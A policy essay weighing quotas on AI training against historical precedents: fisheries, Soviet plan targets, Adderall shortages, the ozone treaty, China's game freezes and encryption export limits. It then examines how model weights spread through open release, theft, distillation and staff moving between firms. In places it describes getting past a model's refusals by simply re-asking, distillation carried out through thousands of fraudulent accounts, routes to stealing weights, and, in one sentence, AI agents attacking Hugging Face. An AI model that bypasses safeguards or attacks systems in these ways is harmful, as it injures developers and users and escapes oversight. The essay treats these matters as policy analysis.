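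The managers had expected this, so they limited how much quota one person could own and how much fish one boat could land, and reserved some quota for small boats. These rules kept some variety in the fleet but reduced the savings from using fewer boats. Szymkowiak and colleagues carefully measured the decline in boats and quota holders but do not claim that the quotas caused all of it. In the last ten years of the period, for example, smaller catch limits also gave holders a reason to fish from the same boat.

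Training permits would concentrate in the same way if firms could trade them and large laboratories could make more money from each one.

Crews can also earn more from a quota by landing only large cod and throwing small ones back, though most of the small fish die. Limited space on the boat creates the same incentive even where quota is cheap. *Highgrading in Quota-Regulated Fisheries* (Kristofersson and Rickertsen, 2007) found that crews in Iceland's cod fishery did discard fish, but found no evidence that the price of quota drove them to do it. The study estimated discards at 4.7% of landings for boats with nets and 2.7% for boats with lines, close to official estimates. Iceland bans discarding, and an earlier version of the study, *High-Grading in a Quota-Regulated Fishery*, credits the ban with keeping the amounts small.

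In British Columbia's trawl fishery, individual quotas replaced limits on how much a boat could land per trip. Economic models predicted that crews would discard more fish. Trevor Branch and two other researchers compared discards of 35 species before and after the change and found that they fell for most species, the University of Washington reports. One likely reason is that crews no longer had to throw back everything above the trip limit. Trawlers also carried observers, and marketable fish that a crew threw away counted against its quota.

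An AI developer could do the same under a quota on releases by training ten models and releasing only the best, if the other nine did not count toward the quota.

### Hiding capacity to keep the next target easy

Soviet planners gave each factory an annual output target and paid its manager a bonus for exceeding it. They usually based the next target on the latest output, so a very good year made later targets harder to meet. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A plan target is a minimum rather than a maximum like a quota, but officials set both using information from the firm.

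In 1980 Weitzman, the economist who had compared taxes with quotas, calculated how much the ratchet weakens an incentive. Suppose that planners raise the next target by a fraction λ of any output above the current one, and that the manager discounts future bonuses at a rate of r a year. Of the bonus for one extra tonne, the manager in effect keeps:

r / (r + λ)

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

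- The extra tonne earns one unit of bonus this year.
- It raises next year's target by half a tonne, the following year's by a quarter of a tonne, and so on, if the manager's later output is unchanged.
- The lost bonuses are worth 0.83 units today, so the manager gains only 0.17.

A manager whose targets rise when output rises has little reason to work harder and good reason to hide how much the factory can produce. The effect is smaller for a manager who expects to change jobs soon, because a successor will have to meet the higher targets.

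Joseph Berliner, an American economist, interviewed former Soviet managers and engineers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They described hiding capacity, keeping secret stocks of materials and taking care not to exceed the plan by much. The interviewees had left the country and were speaking from memory, so their accounts show that these practices existed but not how much they reduced Soviet output.

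The behaviour also occurs outside planned economies. In 1944 and 1945, the sociologist Donald Roy worked in a Chicago machine shop that paid workers by the piece. His colleagues deliberately produced less than they could because they expected the company to cut the rate if they earned too much. David Cooper, John Kagel and two colleagues later tested the theory in an experiment with Chinese students and factory managers, published in 1999. Over repeated rounds, participants who played productive firms learned to keep their output down.

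AI regulation would have a ratchet effect if officials based next year's limit on this year's reported performance. For example, a laboratory that hid a more efficient training method would make efficiency appear to improve slowly and might get a looser compute cap.

### Shortage when officials misjudge the need

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits the yearly production of medicines that people are likely to abuse. It sets a national total for each ingredient, and manufacturers apply for shares of it. The total must be high enough to supply patients without leaving a surplus that could reach the black market.

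In October 2022 American regulators announced a shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and narcolepsy. The shortage lasted for years, and pharmacies filled about 10% fewer prescriptions during it, according to an analysis by the health-data company Truveta cited in Reason's *Adderall Shortage Led to 10 Percent Fewer Prescriptions Filled*.

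In a public letter, DEA (2023) denied that its limits were to blame, saying that manufacturers had left enough quota unused in 2022 to make another billion doses. Seventeen of the 18 manufacturers had since promised to use their full quota. According to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, manufacturers sold only about 70% of what the quota allowed. Demand had risen by almost 50% between 2012 and 2021, then jumped again during the pandemic, when patients could get prescriptions through online appointments.

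Reason's *Short on Adderall?* criticizes the DEA for keeping the 2023 quotas for Adderall's ingredients at their 2022 level even after regulators had confirmed a shortage. It also blames a $26 billion legal settlement over opioids, which affected how drug distributors handled controlled medicines. Citeline's *Relying On Perfection In An Imperfect World* adds that the shortage was unusual because the medicines were profitable and more than a dozen companies made them, whereas in most shortages few companies want to make the drug.

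Both sides can be partly right, because the national total is divided among manufacturers. Suppose one company has a quota of 60 and another has 40. If the first has trouble at its factory and makes only 30, the country uses 70% of its total quota, even if the second has customers for another 15 and cannot produce more. The DEA and the Food and Drug Administration recognised this when they asked companies to give up quota they did not plan to use. New York magazine reported a more direct case in 2024, when it wrote that the DEA had stopped Ascent, a generic manufacturer, from making controlled medicines after finding faults in its records.

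If pharmacies filled 10% fewer prescriptions, manufacturers needed to produce about 11% more to make up the difference. Their unused quota would have let them produce about 43% more than they sold. The national total was therefore probably large enough in 2022. The more likely problems were how the DEA divided it and how slowly the agency could move portions between companies.

A proposed DEA rule would have manufacturers report when each production cycle will begin, how long it will last and how long shipping will take. In comments on the rule, Brookings (2026) predicts that the extra data would tighten the DEA's control more than it would help the industry cope with disruption, because better data would not change how officials turn an estimate of need into quotas. Brookings also objects that the rule would split quotas into more categories, and argues that the system needs fewer.

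The DEA has since raised several limits. Filter reports that it increased the total for the main ingredient of Vyvanse, another ADHD medicine, by around 24%. In October 2025, with only three months of the quota year left, it raised the 2025 total for d-amphetamine, Adderall's main ingredient, by a quarter, from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams. According to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*, the agency still denied that patients needed more than the old limit allowed, and justified the increase by citing the development of new products. The DEA announced the 2026 totals on 9 January, after the year had begun (DEA, 2026).

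An AI quota would leave customers short in the same way only if it limited inference as well as training. Under a limit on training alone, companies could still sell access to the models they already have.

### Illegal supply and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to limit production and consumption of CFCs, and they later replaced the limits with a ban. Rich countries had to stop making new CFCs for most uses by the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010.

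That gap created a market for smugglers. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and the United States had put a high tax on the remaining stock. Factories in Russia, India and China could still supply CFCs cheaply. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, which countries could still trade, or claimed that the shipments were only passing through to another country. Most estimates of the amount smuggled into the United States in the mid-1990s were between 10,000 and 20,000 tonnes a year, but these are rough because they came from customs cases and industry reports.

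Smuggling fell as people replaced the old equipment and the remaining factories closed. Russia ended its production in 2000, with money from other governments.

AI chips already meet the two conditions for this kind of smuggling, because factories can still make them legally and buyers in restricted countries still want them.

A second violation came to light in 2018, long after the ban, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old fridges and foam still release CFC-11, but that could not easily explain a sudden increase, so the researchers suspected new production.

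In 2019 a group led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to estimate where the CFC-11 had come from. It found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile sent investigators to Chinese foam factories, where several companies told them they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

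China increased its inspections, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to roughly their level before the increase. The sources of the rest of the global increase are uncertain because large parts of the world had no monitoring station close enough to detect them.

Scientists found the hidden production of CFC-11 because the chemical escapes into the air and stays there for about 50 years. Hidden AI training would be as easy to detect only if it also left a trace that could be measured far from the site.

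Despite these violations, the Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful international limit on an industrial product. Countries have cut production and use of the chemicals it covers by about 99%. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic and about 2040 over most of the world.

Several features of the agreement and the industry help to explain this:

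- A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market.
- Those companies could sell substitutes, so a ban did not end their business.
- Rich countries paid for much of the change in developing countries through a special fund.
- Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside.
- Governments started with a goal of halving production and tightened it in 1990 and 1992, as substitutes improved and evidence of damage grew.

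Researchers cannot easily tell how much each feature contributed, because nearly all were present together. Substitutes probably had the largest effect on how quickly the change happened. DuPont opposed early regulation but supported an international limit from 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

An AI limit could succeed in the same way if a few companies continued to control the supply of advanced chips and developers had another profitable use for the chips, such as serving customers with existing models.

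### China's limits on video games

China's controls on video games are the closest precedent in software. A company needs a government approval number before it can sell a game there. In 2018 approval normally took about three months for a Chinese game and six to ten months for a foreign one, according to Caixin Global's *Video Game Studios in Crisis After Government Freezes Market* (2018). Officials check each game for violence, sexual content and other material they consider unsuitable.

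The approvals stopped in March 2018, after the government reorganised the agencies responsible. It did not announce the freeze, and the public learned of it from a Bloomberg report in August. The regulator then said it would limit the total number of online games and the number of new ones, partly to protect children's eyesight. It did not publish a figure, so companies did not know how large the quota was.

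The regulator resumed approvals in December and had approved about 538 games by February 2019, when it asked companies to stop sending new applications while it dealt with the backlog (Cullen 2019, *Chinese government once again freezes new game approvals*). *As many as 6,000 games could be stuck in China's licensing backlog* (PocketGamer.biz 2019) describes an industry panel whose speakers estimated that China had issued about 2,000 approvals in 2018, compared with some 8,000 in a usual year. They said some companies might wait two years.

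Firms responded in three ways that have parallels in other quota systems. Large publishers relied on games that already had approval. Tencent, the largest, launched 26 games in the first ten months of 2018, compared with about 50 in the whole of 2017. Its monthly rate of launches fell by nearly 40%, but a small studio whose only game lacked approval could launch nothing.

Some game companies bought approval numbers from others. Gizmodo Australia, citing Bloomberg, reports prices of up to 500,000 yuan (then about $70,000), which later fell to between 200,000 and 300,000. Unlike New York's taxi medallions, these approvals were not meant to be sold. A buyer could use an approval for one game to release another, which defeated the purpose of checking the content.

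Small developers also released games without local approval through Steam, an American online shop that Chinese players could reach, Siliconera reports. Other companies tried foreign markets or different businesses. Caixin Global found that few Chinese publishers had succeeded abroad by then, because they had to redesign their games and meet other countries' rules.

The financial damage is harder to measure. At least ten listed companies reported that revenue fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2018, but the freeze covered only part of that period. The research firm Newzoo cut its 2018 forecast for the Chinese market from $37.9 billion to $34.4 billion. One founder told Caixin Global that the market had too many games and companies before the freeze, so some of them would have failed anyway.

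A second freeze began in July 2021, together with strict limits on how long children could play. GamesIndustry.biz's *Around 14,000 studios in China shut down amid ongoing licensing freeze* repeats a state-run newspaper's widely quoted figure of 14,000 closures. The newspaper counted 18,000 closures in 2020, when there was no freeze. Companies closed at about the same rate as in 2020 if the 14,000 closures took place over nine months, as the article says at one point, or at about one and a half times that rate if they took place between July and December. The figure therefore cannot show that the freeze closed 14,000 companies.

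Approvals recovered slowly. In November 2022 the regulator approved 70 games, including Tencent's first major title in 18 months, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022). Fortune (2023) reports that it approved 1,075 in 2023, of which 977 were Chinese and 98 imported. That was still about an eighth of the number the panel considered normal before 2018. The total fell partly because the regulator stopped approving poker and mahjong games, which had been a large share of the earlier total.

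Revenue rose even though the number of new games fell, because players kept spending on older ones. Sales were about 303 billion yuan in 2023, around 40% more than in 2018, according to Chinese industry figures. The limit on new titles therefore did much more harm to companies without a successful game than to those that already had one.

A quota on AI releases would favour established companies in the same way if customers were content with existing models. It would not slow development if laboratories could keep training and using models internally.

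### Which responses have the best evidence

The order below depends on how well researchers measured each response and separated the quota's effect from other causes.

| | Response | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing for a shared quota | 39 American fisheries, each compared with a similar one | The average hides a few fisheries where the season got shorter |
| 2 | Illegal supply | Air measurements of CFC-11 by separate teams | The amounts smuggled in the 1990s are estimates |
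| 3 | Making each unit larger or better | Japanese cars under a quota, compared with trucks under a tariff | The naval and missile cases have no such comparison |
| 4 | Discarding | Estimates from Iceland, and 35 species in British Columbia before and after quotas | Results depend on bans and observers |
| 5 | Concentration of quota | Twenty years of records from Alaska | No comparison group |
| 6 | Trade in approvals, and closures | Press reports and official counts of approved Chinese games | No reliable figure for closures without the freeze |
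| 7 | Shortage | American data on unused quota and unfilled prescriptions | Officials and critics disagree about the cause |
| 8 | Hiding capacity | Interviews, one factory study and experiments | Nobody knows how much capacity managers hid |

Hiding capacity comes last partly because managers who hid it well left no record. Illegal CFC producers also tried to hide, but the gas they released could be detected in the atmosphere.

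## Copies, leaks and imitation of trained models

A training quota limits how many models developers create, but not how many copies are made. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and each copy works as well as the original. A fishing quota, by contrast, limits how many fish reach the market, because fish can't be copied.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

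- File size: 10¹² × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte.
- Copying time on a 10-gigabit line: 8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
- Training time for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s: about 29 days.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the file, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each could run the model. One licensed training run can therefore supply any number of users, including those in countries with no quota.

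A model's weights can spread because the developer publishes them or someone steals them. Competitors can also imitate a model without its weights, by training on its answers or learning the methods behind it.

### Open release

Most of China's leading AI companies publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Users can run these models on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and adapt them to their work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

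The lag between open and closed models determines how long a new capability stays with the companies that hold permits. Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months.

That rule is generous to open models, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of repeated estimates of their scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The true lag may be longer, because open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers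 sometimes hold back their best models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability instead in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from fewer tests.

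| What the tests measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The figures don't show a clear trend, partly because the two organisations use different tests. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

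The gap between laboratories also rises and falls in a cycle, which an average does not show. SemiAnalysis describes a leading laboratory moving ahead with an advance, such as models that reason before they answer, and other laboratories then working out what it did, reproducing it and closing the gap. A quota that began just after such an advance would stay effective for longer than one that began just before the others caught up.

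### How long a national quota would hold

Suppose that a country's quota slows its own developers to a fraction s of their former speed, while open-weight developers abroad continue at the old speed. If the lag was L months when the quota began, the open models draw level after:

L / (1 − s) months

| Speed of licensed developers | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped (s = 0) | 4 months | 7 months |
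| Half the old speed (s = 0.5) | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters (s = 0.75) | 16 months | 28 months |

If the quota stopped frontier training altogether, anyone could download an equally capable model in less than a year. The formula assumes that foreign developers lose nothing when the leaders slow down. The AI Futures Project assumes that they would lose a good deal, so its estimate of the time China would need to catch up is longer, at about a year.

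If the quota limits the number of companies but not how fast they advance, open models never catch up with the newest licensed model. They still match each licensed model several months after it appears, so the licensed companies' advantage at any given level of capability is temporary.

A quota that also covered the open-weight developers would avoid this problem. The lag could also grow for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which gives them a reason to start charging for their best models. But their choices are hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

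ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier of open models to China instead of reducing attacks. Only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models with the strongest hacking abilities, so other countries may have to build their defences on Chinese open-weight models. The measured lag suggests that the best models are still American and closed. But a quota that made American models scarcer or more expensive would probably push more customers to Chinese ones.

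### Theft

The best-known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

No foreign state was publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a competent spy would copy them and try to leave no trace. In a 2024 study, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, break-ins and attacks on suppliers.

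The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If no more than 10 megabits a second can get out unnoticed, a thief needs about nine days to send a terabyte. The thief could halve that time by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, with some loss of quality. Such a limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, so a developer also has to restrict who can access them.

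A quota makes stealing trained models more attractive. If only three companies may train at the frontier, their models are worth more to everyone who failed to get a permit, and a thief avoids both the cost of training and the wait for approval.

### Distillation through a paid service

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on a large number of answers from a stronger one, the teacher. An imitator can do this without the teacher's weights. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors to distil them.

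Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

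In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Anthropic's data supports that description better for some firms than for others. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic found, though it may have taken more from other companies' models.

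The training itself can be cheap. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this in about 33 hours. A licence threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 13,000 times too high to cover it, unless the law also counted the compute used to pretrain the student model.

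DeepSeek's own experiment shows what such students can learn. It distilled R1 into versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
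| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher, while the smallest scored less than half as high as the teacher on both tests. Students may also do worse on tasks that differ from the tests, especially tasks that need broad knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company match broad frontier abilities with several times less computation, but not ten times less. The estimate is rough because some of its examples measure savings in data and others measure savings in model size.

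The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and company records from China. Reuters found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industry, where it preserved selected skills in small, cheap models. Distillation could not reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

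Developers can hide a model's reasoning, check customers' identities and ban suspicious accounts. Anthropic often bans distillers within two hours of a campaign starting, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The same article repeats a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that a laboratory can buy conversations other people have had with a model. This is much harder to stop because the developer sees only ordinary customers.

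To close the route completely, a licensee would have to stop selling access to its best models. It could still sell weaker ones, or serve a few customers it knew well.

### Methods, papers and staff

Even a developer that sold nothing would lose some of its ideas to competitors. Researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to friends, and competitors learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, several laboratories built their own within months. One was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. In biology, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release.

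A competitor who knows a method still has to make it work. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months, during which the leaders move further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind GLM, use more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying ideas has evidently not removed their need to experiment. Large laboratories also learn from small ones by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

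Governments have few ways to stop AI know-how from leaving with employees. They can prosecute theft. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. But engineers who change jobs keep their skills, and California law voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

An older forecast shows how these routes can upset a plan based on chips alone. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predicted that countries without advanced chips would reach any given capability two to three years after the leaders. The lag measured in 2026 was several times shorter. Copying explains only part of the error, because the forecast assumed that export controls would work perfectly, and Chinese companies smuggled and rented chips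 as well as distilling American models. In 2024 CNAS already concluded that limits on computation would slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it, and it recommended controls on some trained models too.

### Recall

In June 2026 Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for every customer within hours because it held the weights. A developer can also fix a hosted model's safeguards, watch for misuse and ban individual users. It cannot take back answers customers have already collected, and switching off its servers has no effect on a stolen copy.

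AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. Users can remove the safeguards and pass the file on. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because someone who has the weights can usually reverse that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

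A government could order websites to delete a model's weights and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would deter casual users and businesses that want to obey the law. After LLaMA leaked, Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the weights continued to circulate. Someone who has already downloaded a model and owns enough chips can ignore such an order.

### Where a licence has to apply

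The choice between a licence before training, rules on weight security and a licence for release looks different once copying is taken into account:

| Route | Licence before training | Rules on weight security | Licence for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Prevents it only if officials refuse the run | No effect | Prevents it if required before the first upload |
| Theft | Prevents it only if officials refuse the run | Makes it harder | Comes too late |
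| Distillation | Reduces the number of teachers | Little effect | Can restrict who uses the model |
| Spread of methods | Reduces the number of new discoveries | Helps if the rules also protect research | Little effect |

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an American proposal from about 2023, would require three licences. Anyone who gathered more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the first, along with adequate cybersecurity. A developer would need the second for a large training run, and would have to keep the model isolated until officials had checked it. The developer would need the third before giving others access to the model, with easier conditions for a hosted model than for published weights.

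According to the proposal, officials have to know about the model before it is uploaded, because uploading a file anonymously is so easy. The proposal also acknowledges that a licence to publish weights can work only once. After the first upload, individuals could modify the model on a few chips and republish it, and no agency could find them all.

A regulator who reviews an open release should therefore test the model without its safeguards and after further training by skilled people, because some users will remove the safeguards and train the model further. For a hosted model, the regulator can count the safeguards in the developer's favour. A cautious regulator could require, say, six months of hosted use before publication, so that officials could observe misuse while the developer could still respond.

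The proposal suggests using a model's size, such as 100 billion parameters, as a simple trigger for the release review. This would now miss too many capable models. The most capable of the models distilled from R1, for example, has a third as many parameters.

### The American limits on encryption

The closest precedent for controlling software that anyone can copy is the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The government classed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, because strong encryption abroad would hinder its spies. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it.

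The main limit was a ceiling on key length. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so small changes in the ceiling matter a great deal:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
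| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case without charges in January 1996.

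The export rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption source code, but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. The following year MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

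Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules directly in a 1995 lawsuit. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption method called Snuffle, and officials had told him he would need a licence to publish it online. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court later withdrew that ruling. A judge dismissed his remaining claims in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules he feared.

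Meanwhile the government raised the limit on key length for exports in steps. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year.

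Foreign competition added to the pressure. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the limits cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after one review, and let people publish source code online if they told officials where it was. Exports to a few hostile countries remained illegal.

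The limits failed to keep strong encryption from determined users, but they delayed its everyday use because companies sold weak products abroad for most of the decade. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys, which let attackers read traffic that should have been secure.

### Where the comparison fails

Zimmermann wrote PGP on a personal computer, using mathematics that had been public since the 1970s. A developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and some of the methods are secret. This is why encryption products came from 35 countries, while only a handful of companies make models near the frontier. A government might be able to limit frontier training by counting computers, which could not have worked for encryption software.

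PGP's users could also run it on any home computer, but running a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 H100 GPUs, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A criminal group or a small company could buy or rent them, but most individuals could not afford to buy them.

A good encryption method can remain secure for decades, so one leak was enough to give others lasting use of it. A leaked AI model remains useful for whatever it could already do, but it falls behind the frontier within months, and anyone who wants the next model has to obtain that too. Delaying access was worth little for encryption, but it could be worth more for AI if defenders use the time to repair their software.

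Printing the model would be impractical, since a terabyte written out as text would fill about 670 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. But the file can cross the internet in minutes, so nobody needs a printed copy. The encryption precedent is therefore a good guide to what happens after a developer publishes weights, but not to whether a government can limit training in the first place.

### What remains of a quota

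Supporters of limits have three replies to the argument from copying.

Creating a new frontier model still takes scarce chips, even if existing models are copied or leaked. Epoch AI considers computation the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that distillation and copied methods can make up for having ten times less of it. If this is right, a quota that covers every large cluster still stops the frontier from advancing, and copying only spreads the abilities of existing models. If it is wrong, a developer could turn a stolen or published model into a better one, perhaps through post-training alone.

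Large-scale use takes chips as well. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so an H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second produces about 200 tokens a second. That is enough for four AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second:

| Agents at work | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 250 | 350 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 350 megawatts |

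The true numbers could be several times higher or lower. Chips do less useful arithmetic when they answer requests than when they train, but many models use only part of their parameters for each token. Either way, someone who steals a model could not run a million copies to do AI research without a data centre that inspectors could find.

Small-scale use is much harder to limit and can do serious harm. The need for chips protects against mass automation, but it does not stop a capable criminal with a modest budget. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attacks, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

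The third reply is that a licence can require good security. Officials could require companies to limit outgoing data, check staff and customers, and offer their models only through hosted access, then withdraw the licence from any company that failed an inspection. If the security works, companies keep control of their models and can still recall them. A stolen model can't be recalled, although the thief still needs chips to use it widely or to build its successor.

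| Reply | What a quota still limits if the reply holds | What it still limits if the reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| New models need scarce chips | The highest capability that anyone has | Only how soon others reach the next level |
| Large-scale use needs chips | The number of copies at work | Neither large nor small uses of a copied model |
| Licences can require security | Who has the newest closed models | How many new models exist, but not who has them |

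These replies depend on which developers the rules cover. An American licence can impose security requirements on American laboratories, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. While foreign developers remain outside the quota and four to seven months behind, even perfect security at American laboratories keeps a new capability exclusive for only about that long.
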